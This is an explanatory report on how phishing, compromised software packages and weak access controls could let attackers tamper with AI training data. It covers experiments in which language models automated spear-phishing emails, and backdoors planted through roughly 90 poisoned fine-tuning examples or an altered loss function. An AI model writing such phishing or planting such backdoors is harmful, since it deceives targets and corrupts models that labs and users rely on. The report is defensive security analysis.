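Fake recruiters also target developers. In January 2026, Jamf Threat Labs described a North Korea-linked campaign that presented coding projects for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, as part of a job interview. The projects let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. An earlier campaign sent job offers to blockchain developers and directed them to a fake AI workspace that installed a password stealer, according to HEAL Security.

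Other pages persuade people to install malware themselves by pasting a command into their computer's terminal. The page presents the command as an installation step or as part of a test to prove they are human. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a fake human check that installed Odyssey, which steals credentials from Macs. Such malware can copy saved passwords, session cookies and tokens all at once.

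Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes a version aimed at people searching for AI developer tools. The attackers bought Google search ads that drew more than 2,000 victims, and they used 106 web addresses in seven weeks. They later put their material in shared chats on claude.ai, the real website of Anthropic's chatbot, so checking the address would not have helped. In October, *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reported similar fake downloads and setup guides for ChatGPT and Claude in an analysis of 1,258 suspicious samples.

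### Why people who build AI are worth phishing

With one login, an engineer who trains models may be able to read the training data, start expensive machines and overwrite saved weights. Few other jobs come with this much access to a company's most valuable property.

Many of the engineer's credentials are also stored on a laptop, because command-line tools for code, cloud storage and model hosting often save a token in a file. These tokens can stay valid for months, and an attacker who uses malware to copy one doesn't have to sign in.

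AI staff try new tools constantly, so an invitation to connect an account or paste an installation command looks like ordinary work. Push Security made a similar point about employees in general, who want the latest AI tools. Attackers had also used AI brands before the autumn. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that a three-day campaign impersonating Anthropic had collected credentials and access tokens in April.

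Researchers' papers, code and professional profiles show what they work on and with whom. Microsoft believes the help-desk callers studied their targets through such public sources. But these campaign reports don't include a count of victims at AI labs, so they don't show whether AI staff receive more phishing than other engineers.

### What AI has done to phishing

Attackers used to spend perhaps half an hour preparing a personalised email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do this work in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For two of the four groups, an AI agent searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from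 the results.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down until mail filters accepted it | 12% |
| Written by human experts, same text for the whole group | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person correcting mistakes | 56% |

The automated emails cost about four cents each, while researching each recipient and writing the email by hand took 34 minutes. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, at most 44% of recipients clicked a link in the AI-written emails, compared with up to 79% for human-written ones.

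With about 25 people per group, the 54% click rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The participants had also told the researchers their field and were expecting emails from strangers. The experiment shows that personalised emails draw more clicks than spam, but it was too small to establish that AI matched experts. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates.

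A much larger experiment found lower rates, and emails written by a person clearly did better than those written by language models. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted all 7,741 staff at a German university, starting only from their email addresses. Language models running on the team's own computers read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile and turned it into an email. For comparison, an experienced researcher wrote 100 personalised emails, spending seven minutes on each.

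| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by language models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Same text for everyone, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Same text for everyone, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues divide clicks by emails sent, which gives a 10.0% click rate for personalised emails, and conclude that personalisation nearly tripled clicks. That comparison isn't quite fair, because everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. Among the 600 people who had public information but got a generic email, about 6% clicked, so personalisation less than doubled the rate for similar people.

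The automated emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher worked about 29 minutes per click. For a criminal who can use any of thousands of accounts, the automated method is clearly better. Someone targeting one particular engineer at an AI lab might still write the email by hand.

The click rate was about 6% among people with the longest public profiles, compared with about 12% among those with short or medium-length ones. The models may have made poor use of long profiles, whereas a human attacker could presumably pick out the one detail that matters. Alternatively, people with a large public presence may be warier of strangers.

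The university's staff had received a warning about the exercise, which probably reduced clicks, but its spam filter let every message through, which increased them. The team also used fairly small open models, and neither experiment tested the strongest models of 2026. A more recent study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), measured people's opinions of emails rather than clicks. Participants gave AI-written emails based on social media an average realism score of 4.17, while a separate group gave real phishing emails 3.77. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it.

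Language models can also screen incoming mail. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

### Whether training helps people resist

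Companies commonly send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The hospital randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them fake phishing emails over eight monthly rounds in 2023. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In each of the other four, they got a different type of lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had clicked on.

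Training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. The least convincing email fooled 1.8% of recipients, while the most convincing, about a change in vacation policy, fooled 30.8%. The vacation email fooled 31.0% of the untrained group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of the trained groups. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

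Over half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later, but they may already have been more careful. People who finished a lesson they only had to read showed no such reduction, so the interactive exercise itself may have helped. The hospital's separate annual security course made no measurable difference, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it a year earlier.

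Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. A later, smaller study by the same researchers found that training helped slightly, but emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well.

Even a real improvement of 1.7 points would do little for a team whose members can all edit the training data. If each of 20 engineers has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.90²⁰, or 88%. Lowering each engineer's chance to 8.3% only reduces that to 82%. Training might still be worthwhile if it makes people report suspicious emails sooner, which the hospital trial did not measure. But someone will probably still click, so the sign-in method has to protect the account even when a person is fooled.

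### How a passkey defeats a relay

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one for making digital signatures and a public one for checking them. Suppose the lamp shop's staff sign in at login.lampshop.example. When an employee sets up a passkey, their phone creates both keys, labels the private one "lampshop.example" and sends the site only the public one.

Each later sign-in has five steps:

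1. The site sends a challenge, a long random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser checks that the page's address belongs to lampshop.example, then writes the challenge and the address into a short record.
3. The phone finds the passkey for lampshop.example, and the employee unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
4. The phone signs the record together with some data of its own, which includes a hash of "lampshop.example".
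5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

In symbols, where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, the phone calculates

signature = Sign(private key, phone's data ‖ hash(record))

Suppose an attacker runs a relay at lampshop.signin.example. The relay can get a fresh challenge from the real site and pass it to the employee's browser. But the page's address doesn't belong to lampshop.example, so the browser won't use the employee's passkey for that site. If the relay requests a passkey for its own address instead, the phone won't have one.

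Even if a faulty browser signed anyway, the real site would reject the signed record because it would contain the relay's address. If the attacker replaced that with the real site's address, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match. A six-digit code contains no address, so it works for whoever enters it first.

Phishing-resistant sign-in methods, including hardware security keys and passkeys, don't depend on the employee noticing the attack. Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) recommends them against advanced phishing, and Island calls them the structural defence against relays such as NovaCookies.

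The private key never leaves a hardware security key, but many password managers copy passkeys between a person's devices for convenience. SpecterOps' *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks* (2026) covers both kinds and shows that some programs, including Bitwarden and KeePassXC, let users export their passkeys. Anyone who obtained an unencrypted export could sign in from another computer. A hardware key is therefore safer for accounts that can change training data or release a model.

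### What still gets through

A passkey protects the moment of signing in, so attacks that happen afterwards, or that use another route into the account, can still succeed.

| Attack | What the attacker ends up with | Does a passkey stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Password, sometimes a one-time code | Yes, if the account accepts nothing weaker |
| Relay | Password and session cookie | Yes, if the account accepts nothing weaker |
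| Device-code request | A token for the attacker's program | No, the victim signs in at the real site |
| App authorisation | A token for the attacker's app | No, for the same reason |
| Malicious project or command | Cookies, tokens and passwords stored on the computer | No, the victim has already signed in |

Many accounts with a passkey also accept a password and a code, in case the owner loses their phone. A relay can hide the passkey option and show only the password and code. Adding passkeys while keeping the old methods therefore makes signing in easier but not necessarily much safer. An administrator has to switch off the old methods, at least for accounts with important permissions.

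An employee who loses a phone needs another way to sign in, and that route can be the weakest. An attacker can call the help desk, pose as the employee and ask for a reset. One specialist quoted by SC Media described the passkey calls as a script that criminals run at scale on any help desk or user who will fall for it. A help desk can protect itself by calling the employee back on a number already in the company's records, or by having the employee's manager confirm the request on a video call. Voice and video clones have made the video check less reliable, though.

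Adding a new passkey should also require more than a password and a code, or an attacker who gets in once can register a passkey of their own. Okta advises companies to limit such changes by network and device, and to notify the account's owner every time. The notification is weaker protection than it seems, because the attackers Bordjiba studied had prepared their victims to expect it.

A company can block device-code sign-in for everyone who doesn't need it, and let only administrators approve new apps. Some systems tie a session to a key stored on one device, so a stolen cookie doesn't work elsewhere. Shorter sessions also help, but in one of Microsoft's cases the intruder searched through internal applications and sensitive files within an hour.

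After a break-in, companies need to do more than change the password. Microsoft advises them to cancel every open session and remove any sign-in method the attacker added. Companies also need to replace any API tokens the attacker could have copied.

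## How often phishing is the way in, and what the traced incidents show

An attacker can get into a training pipeline by phishing, exploiting a flaw in unpatched software, buying a leaked password or stealing a key from one of the lab's suppliers. Several organisations count how break-ins start, and their figures for phishing range from 6% to about 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they count as phishing.

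### Verizon's count

The best-known figures come from the American telecoms company Verizon. Its annual Data Breach Investigations Report, or DBIR, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and cyber insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives these first steps:

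| First step | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% |
| Abusing a credential the attacker already has | 13% |
| Pretexting | 6% |

Pretexting means winning someone's trust with an invented story, usually in a live exchange such as a call from a fake help desk. The shares leave out breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misuse of their own access. They add up to 66% because Verizon lists only selected categories.

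In the previous edition, credential abuse led with 22% and software flaws had 20%. Part of that change comes from Verizon adding pretexting to its list of first steps in 2026, a category that took in some breaches it would once have counted as credential abuse. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16%, according to Verizon's full report, *2026 DBIR* (2026). Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, points out that phishing and credential abuse would then total 32%, one point more than software flaws. Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against phishing and credential abuse, but the arithmetic is right.

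Verizon also began collecting more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, and the number of breaches in its sample nearly doubled. A gang that exploits one flaw at hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches with the same first step. Some of the rise in software flaws as the way in may therefore reflect which campaigns Verizon had data on.

Verizon also defines phishing more narrowly than most people do, as emails and texts that the victim answers in their own time. It classes phone calls as pretexting, and web pages that persuade someone to paste a harmful command as "baiting", which isn't in its list of first steps. If phishing means any deception that gets a person to give up a login, approve a request or run a command, its share is at least about 22%, the sum of Verizon's figures for phishing and pretexting.

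Some of the credential abuse belongs there too, since an attacker may have phished the password months earlier. Investigators often can't tell, because passwords also come from malware and old breaches. If attackers had phished all of those credentials, the share would reach 35%, not counting baiting. Verizon's data suggests that deception starts between a fifth and a little over a third of breaches.

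Someone who gets in through a flaw in a server will usually then look for passwords and tokens. Credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share in which it was the first step. The 39% figure may be more useful to a lab protecting its training data, because write access normally belongs to a particular person or program, and an intruder who came in through a software flaw may still need a credential to change anything.

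### Clicks and the effect of AI

Companies that run phishing simulations also gave Verizon their results. In the median email campaign, 1.4% of recipients clicked, compared with about 2% in the median campaign by phone call or text message. In its press material, Verizon describes this as a 40% higher success rate, but the phone and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email.

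Both rates are far below the 10% in the experiment at a German university and the 30.8% for the hospital's email about vacation policy. Perhaps routine company tests use duller emails that staff have learned to recognise. Even at a 1.4% click rate, sending one email to each of the 20 engineers in the earlier example gives about a 25% chance of at least one click, and sending ten to each gives about a 94% chance, if every click is independent. A click alone doesn't give the attacker a login, though, and a passkey can still prevent the theft.

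Phishing had the same 16% share in both editions, although attackers had started using language models to write their emails. Verizon and Anthropic looked at 793 attackers whom Anthropic had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Orlando reports that where these attackers used AI to get in, 44% of the activity involved phishing and 32% software flaws. AI may have made phishing less work without making it succeed more often against companies with decent defences.

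But the number of phishing attacks could have grown while their share stayed constant, if every other route grew at the same pace. Verizon's breach data also stops in October 2025, so it can't show any effect of AI models from 2026.

### Why other counts disagree

Mandiant, which Google owns, investigates break-ins for clients. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) bases its 2025 figures on over 500,000 hours of these investigations. Software flaws were the most common way in, at 32%, very close to Verizon's figure. Phone phishing accounted for 11% and email phishing for only 6%. Email phishing had accounted for 14% a year earlier, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026).

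Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with a "prior compromise", meaning that one criminal group had already got in and passed its access to another. The first group often used malicious advertisements or web pages with instructions to paste a command. Some of these cases would count as phishing under a broad definition, so Mandiant's 17% for email and phone together is probably too low.

In Mandiant's cloud cases, by contrast, phone phishing was the most common way in (23%), followed by break-ins through another company (17%), stolen credentials (16%), email phishing (15%) and insiders (14%). Software flaws accounted for only 6%. SecurityWeek attributes the high figure for phone phishing largely to two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, so it could fall quickly if the police caught them. Still, AI developers keep much of their data and many of their models in cloud services,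 so these figures may be a better guide for them than the overall ones.

Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) covers only three months of cases from another incident-response team. Phishing was the most common way in for the first time since the second quarter of 2025, accounting for over a third of the cases in which the team could identify the first step. Public administration and health care each made up 24% of the caseload, so a few clients in one sector can move the ranking.

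ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported the highest share for phishing. In its October 2025 threat review, phishing was the first step in about 60% of attacks, and software flaws were the first step in about 21%. ENISA's phishing category included phone calls, malicious advertisements and emails carrying malware, several of which Verizon puts in other categories.

| Count | Software flaws | Phishing by message or phone |
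|---|---|---|
| Verizon, phishing plus pretexting | 31% | 22% |
| Mandiant, all cases | 32% | 17% |
| Mandiant, cloud cases | 6% | 38% |
| ENISA, also including malicious advertisements | 21% | 60% |

IBM's annual study of breach costs also ranks phishing as the most common first step in a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study at 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* reports that phishing had only just replaced stolen credentials at the top in IBM's 2025 edition. If so, phishing has ranked first for at most two years running, not the four that SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* describes.

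IBM's sample also differs from Verizon's in ways that tend to raise phishing's share. It covers breaches that exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records, which leaves out the largest thefts. One mass campaign also can't dominate a sample of 602 organisations as it can a bulk collection of 22,000 breaches.

Estimates of how often phishing is the way in also depend on what investigators can see. According to Orlando, Verizon found the paste-a-command trick in 2.7% of attacks blocked in the browser, while Microsoft found it was the most common first step, used in 47% of the attacks it observed. An investigator who finds malware on a laptop but has no record of the web page that preceded it will probably record the attack as a "malware download".

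Most of these counts also leave out incidents where the way in is unknown. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that Mandiant's percentages cover only investigations that identified the first step. The excluded incidents may well differ from the rest. Some spies stay inside a network for more than a year, and many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so the record of how the spies got in may be gone before anyone finds them.

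### Figures for AI systems

None of these counts separates out companies that train models. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with phishing varied by industry, with 13% in manufacturing and 22% in education. High-tech companies were the most frequent targets in Mandiant's investigations, at 17%, but that group includes far more than AI labs.

IBM found that 92% of the companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems, according to Joos (2026) in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. The figure in the 2025 edition of IBM's report was 97%, according to PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches*.

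Neither percentage means much unless we know what share of all companies lack such controls. If about 90% of all companies lack them, a figure of 92% would not show that weak controls are linked to incidents.

The companies also judged their own controls, and one that has just had an incident is likely to call its controls inadequate.

The group is also small. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports that 13% of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition, or about 78, had an AI-related breach. If the 2026 group was of similar size, only about six organisations in it had adequate controls.

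These companies mostly use AI rather than build it. In about one in five cases, the attacker got in through a compromised programming interface, a connected app or a badly configured cloud service. Phishing therefore accounts for at most some of the attacks, and the figure doesn't measure how often attackers tamper with training data. For AI developers, the available evidence is limited to individual incidents.

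### Phished package maintainers

Most training code relies on free software packages that volunteers or small companies maintain. Programmers download Python packages from a site called PyPI and JavaScript packages from one called npm. Anyone who controls a maintainer's account can publish a new version of a package, and many computers install new versions automatically. An attacker who phishes one maintainer can therefore get their own code onto many machines.

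In September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained some of the most popular packages on npm, received a request to update the account's two-factor login from an email address that resembled npm's own. Junon entered a password and a one-time code on a fake page, and the attacker used them to publish altered versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug. Together, these packages had more than two billion downloads a week. The altered versions contained code meant to redirect cryptocurrency payments to the attacker, and were online for only a few hours.

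Attackers had used the same trick on maintainers of PyPI packages that July, sending them to a copy of PyPI's login page. Malicious releases of num2words, a package that spells out numbers, followed.

Attackers put more effort into compromising axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to fetch data from the web. In March 2026 they posed as a company, invited the package's maintainer to a chat workspace and a video call, and got malware onto the maintainer's computer. They then published two versions of axios that gave them remote control of any machine that installed either one.

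In each of these cases, deceiving one person led to a change in software that other people trusted. The attackers wanted money, passwords and control of computers, and the code they added didn't target models or datasets. But an attacker who took over a training library this way could add a loss function like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, which creates a backdoor in the model without changing the training data.

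### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

In March 2026, attackers reached an AI data supplier through two other organisations' software, and the known chain of events doesn't begin with phishing.

It begins with Trivy, a free program that checks software for known security flaws. In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub, where its developers keep the code. They stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security (2026), which develops Trivy.

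The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some and didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and altered 76 of the 77 versions of a component that runs Trivy automatically on GitHub.

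One of the projects that used Trivy was LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call hundreds of language models through a single interface. Its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes the software, ran Trivy as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates*. The pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy it used, every step ran in one shared environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. When the poisoned version of Trivy ran, it could read those credentials.

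At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used what they had stolen to upload a malicious release of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, then uploaded a second 13 minutes later. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

The malware searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and access tokens, encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. In the second release, the malware ran every time Python started in the same environment, even if no program used LiteLLM.

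A bug exposed the malware by making it launch copies of itself until a computer at the research company FutureSearch crashed, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion of the problem and that the owner's account closed the discussion. The attackers had apparently taken over maintainers' accounts as well.

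Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the site blocked further downloads. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to the English health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

The figure of 40 minutes can't be right, because PyPI would then have blocked the package at 11:19, before FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48. Forty minutes is also too short to account for the downloads. LiteLLM gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute, so there would be at most about 80,000 in 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases alone.

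PyPI's figure is the best because PyPI runs the site and imposed the block. At its average of about 1,700 installs a minute, 2 hours and 32 minutes would bring roughly 258,000 installs, and the malicious releases made up 46% of that number. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of its components, were not affected.

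The same group struck again three days later, on 27 March, publishing malicious releases of telnyx, a package for phone services. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine it. Datadog Security Labs calls the group's campaign TeamPCP and lists several other victims, including the security company Checkmarx. Such attacks can lead to more, because each infected developer may hold tokens for publishing other packages.

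LiteLLM's releases potentially exposed more than 2,100 organisations. They did hit Mercor, which hires specialists to write and check training data for AI labs. Its role makes this the most worrying breach in the chain. Experiments have planted a backdoor with 90 altered examples, and someone with write access at a data supplier could slip that many into datasets bound for several labs. But the public accounts of the Mercor breach concern stolen data and don't describe any change to the data Mercor delivered.

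Verizon found that a third party played some part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This suggests that breaches involving suppliers are common, but Verizon's definition is broad and includes any attack on a flaw in a product that the victim bought. Most of those cases are very different from the LiteLLM attack.

### Attacks on AI organisations and the people around them

An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 started with a dataset that exploited flaws in the code that processed it, so the attacker didn't need anyone's password to begin. The file attacked the computers that read it and didn't affect what any model learned, so this wasn't data poisoning. Still, a site that accepts datasets from strangers has to treat them as possible malware.

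Researchers broke into OpenAI in September 2026. This is evidence that outsiders can get into a leading lab, but it can't show how often criminals or spies do.

A China-linked phishing campaign that became public in October 2026 targeted experts on AI policy. Such experts rarely have permission to change a lab's training data. The attackers probably wanted to read their emails and drafts, which would interest a government that wants to know what rules other countries are planning.

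In Verizon's data, about 25% of incidents with an espionage motive involved deception, and the attackers tended to build a relationship with the target over a long period. Some used fake job offers or infected coding projects, like those aimed at developers. A policy expert and a training engineer could both fall for such an approach, but the engineer's account might have write access.

### Theft and tampering

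Setting the best-documented cases beside the sabotage that ByteDance alleges shows where each one stopped.

| Case | First step | Credential the attacker used | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm packages, September 2025 | Phishing email | Password and one-time code | 18 software packages |
| Trivy, February to March 2026 | Mistake in workflow settings | Access token | A security scanner |
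| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Poisoned scanner | Publishing credentials | Two software releases |
| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | None, the accused worked there | The intern's own access | Training runs |

None of the incidents traced here began with phishing and ended with a poisoned model, but each step has happened separately. Phishing has given attackers the ability to change widely used software, and malicious software has reached a company that supplies training data. An insider has admitted interfering with colleagues' training jobs, though he disputes how far it went. There is no obvious technical barrier to an attacker combining these steps.

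Breach statistics can't show how often this happens, because they mostly count data theft. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised party obtained data. If an intruder altered a lab's training examples but copied nothing, Verizon would class that as an incident and not include it in the 22,000 breaches.

Thieves are also easier to notice than poisoners, because many of them contact the victim to demand a ransom. In 14% of Mandiant's investigations, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Someone who had planted a backdoor would have good reason to keep quiet, and the backdoored models in experiments passed ordinary tests.

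Tampering is probably much rarer than theft. A criminal can sell stolen data or demand a ransom within days, while an attacker who poisons training data has to wait for the model to finish training and then find a way to use the backdoor. This matters less to a government or a competitor, which could wait longer.

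## Access-control lists and API tokens

An intruder needs an account or token with write access to alter a lab's training data, so a lab can protect itself by giving write access to fewer people and programs. IBM's figures on access controls don't measure how much this helps, so it is more useful to compare what the same intruder could do in a loosely protected data store and in a tightly protected one.

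### How a system decides a request

A request to a storage system has three parts: an identity, an action and a resource. "Ana wants to overwrite refunds.csv" is a complete request. Once the system has authenticated Ana's account, it searches the file's access-control list for entries that match. Many cloud services then apply this rule:

allowed = (at least one matching entry allows it) and (no matching entry denies it)

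If no entry matches, the system refuses the request. Other systems check the list from the top and apply the first entry that matches, so the order of the entries matters. On those systems, a line allowing everyone would let Ana in if it stood above a line denying her.

Separate entries for every person soon become hard to maintain. Administrators therefore create roles, such as "curator", give each role permissions and assign people to it. When Ana moves to another team, an administrator only has to remove Ana from the old role. Often nobody does, and Ana ends up with the permissions of both jobs. This breaks the principle of least privilege, which means giving people and programs only the permissions they need for their task.

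The most powerful permission is the right to edit an access-control list, because anyone who has it can grant themselves all the others. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 83% of the incidents in Verizon's 2026 data in which an intruder gained permissions involved no software flaw. It attributes them to wrong settings, excessive permissions and stolen credentials.

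### One data store under two lists

Suppose a small lab keeps its training data in a store with four kinds of folder. "Raw" holds whatever the crawler collected, "approved" holds the data that goes into training, "models" holds saved weights, and each researcher has a personal folder for experiments. The lab employs 5 curators, who choose and clean the data, and 45 researchers.

| Identity | Loose list | Tight list |
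|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Read, write and delete everywhere | Add new files to "raw" |
| 5 curators | Read, write and delete everywhere | Read "raw", propose and approve changes to "approved" |
| Training job | Read, write and delete everywhere | Read "approved", add new files to "models" |
| 45 researchers | Read, write and delete everywhere | Read "approved", write and delete in their own folders |

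If an attacker phishes one researcher under the loose list, the attacker can add examples to the fine-tuning data after the lab's filters have run. Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 examples to create a backdoor. The attacker could also replace a finished model in "models", or delete the original data so that nobody can compare it with the altered version.

Under the tight list, the same account can still copy everything in "approved", so the list does little to prevent theft. But the attacker can change only the researcher's own folder. Those changes might spoil an experiment, or spread if a colleague reuses the files, but they don't affect the data for the next model. To poison that data, the attacker would have to find another credential or persuade a curator to accept a poisoned file.

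The training code needs a strict access-control list, as the data store does. A training job runs under its own identity, so anyone who can edit its code can use its permissions. If all 45 researchers can change that code without review, an attacker with one of their accounts could tamper with the loss calculation without changing the data, a method Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated.

### A second approver and old versions

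An attacker who phishes a curator gets a more useful account. With two-person approval, that account isn't enough on its own. One curator proposes a change to "approved", and the store applies it only after a different curator accepts it. The store also has to cancel the approval if anyone edits the proposal afterwards. Otherwise an attacker could get a harmless change accepted and then swap in a poisoned one.

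The second curator needs to see the changes to the dataset as well as the finished version. Sanderson and colleagues' 90 poisoned examples sat among 24,500. A reviewer who checked 200 at random would have about a 52% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, and might not recognise it. A reviewer who looked at a list of changes would see all 90. Reviewing changes works well for small fine-tuning sets, but nobody can read through all the changes to a pretraining mix.

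The store should also keep old versions of files, so that the lab can compare versions and restore a clean one. With versioning switched on, overwriting a file leaves the earlier version in place, and deleting a file only hides it. Some storage services can lock old versions for a fixed period, so that even an account with permission to delete can't remove them.

Old versions of the data help only once someone suspects a problem. An attacker who knows that the lab keeps them for 90 days may wait until the clean ones have been deleted. Restoring the data doesn't repair a model that has already trained on the poisoned version. To repair the model, the lab needs a record of which version each training run used, and it may have to repeat the run.

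### Why fewer writers matter

If each of n people falls for a phishing campaign with probability p, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Verizon's median simulated email campaign had a click rate of 1.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one click is about 51% for 50 people with write access and 7% for 5. If a change needs two people, the attacker needs two clicks, and the chance of getting them is

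1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| People with write access | At least one clicks | At least two click |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 16% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.2% |

Two-person approval works best when few people can approve. With 50 possible approvers, an attacker would still get two of them to click in about one phishing campaign out of six.

These figures depend on several assumptions. A click doesn't always give the attacker a working login. If only one click in four did, the chance of getting at least one login would be 16% with 50 writers and 1.7% with 5. The formula also assumes that each person receives only one email. Five writers who each receive ten emails have the same 51% risk as 50 writers who each receive one.

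The 1.4% is also a median for routine company tests. At the 10% click rate of the automated emails in Czybik and colleagues' university experiment, an attacker would almost certainly get at least one click among 50 writers and would have a 41% chance of one among five. An attacker who knew the five curators' names could write to each by hand. In the same experiment, 24% of recipients clicked in emails the researcher wrote by hand, a rate that would give a 75% chance of at least one click among the five.

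It is also doubtful that the two curators' mistakes are independent. An email that fools one is more likely to fool the other, and an attacker who controls the first curator's account can use it to ask the second for a quick approval. The true chance of getting past both is therefore probably higher than 0.2%. Cutting the number of people with write access still removes most of the easy targets, and it makes strong protection affordable for the rest, since a lab can more easily buy hardware keys and separate laptops for five people than for fifty.

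### Tokens as a control and a target

When a program presents an API token, the service looks up the identity and permissions attached to it and decides whether to allow the request, much as it would for a person. It doesn't normally require a second proof of identity. Engineers call this a bearer token because it works for whoever holds it.

A token can have fewer permissions than the person who created it. A curator could give the training job a token that can only read "approved", so that an intruder who stole it could copy the data but not alter it. Tokens can be stolen because programs have to store them somewhere, often in a settings file or an environment variable (a value the operating system passes to a program when it starts). Many systems let people choose "full access" when they create a token, which avoids error messages later.

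An expiry date limits how long a stolen token works. A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and half an hour for a one-hour token. Half an hour is still enough for an automated attack. Expiry helps most with tokens that turn up in old logs, backups and chat histories.

Services can also bind a token to one device or program. The program creates a private key, and the service writes a hash of the matching public key into the token. The program signs each request with the private key, and the service rejects any request without a valid signature. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. Malware on the same machine may still be able to make the program sign requests, so binding works better against leaked tokens than against an intruder already on the machine.

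Regularly replacing tokens, called rotation, cuts off undetected thieves. After a known theft, the old tokens have to stop working before new ones are issued, but Trivy's developers missed this step. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how a leaked key that nobody had revoked led to a malicious Python release.

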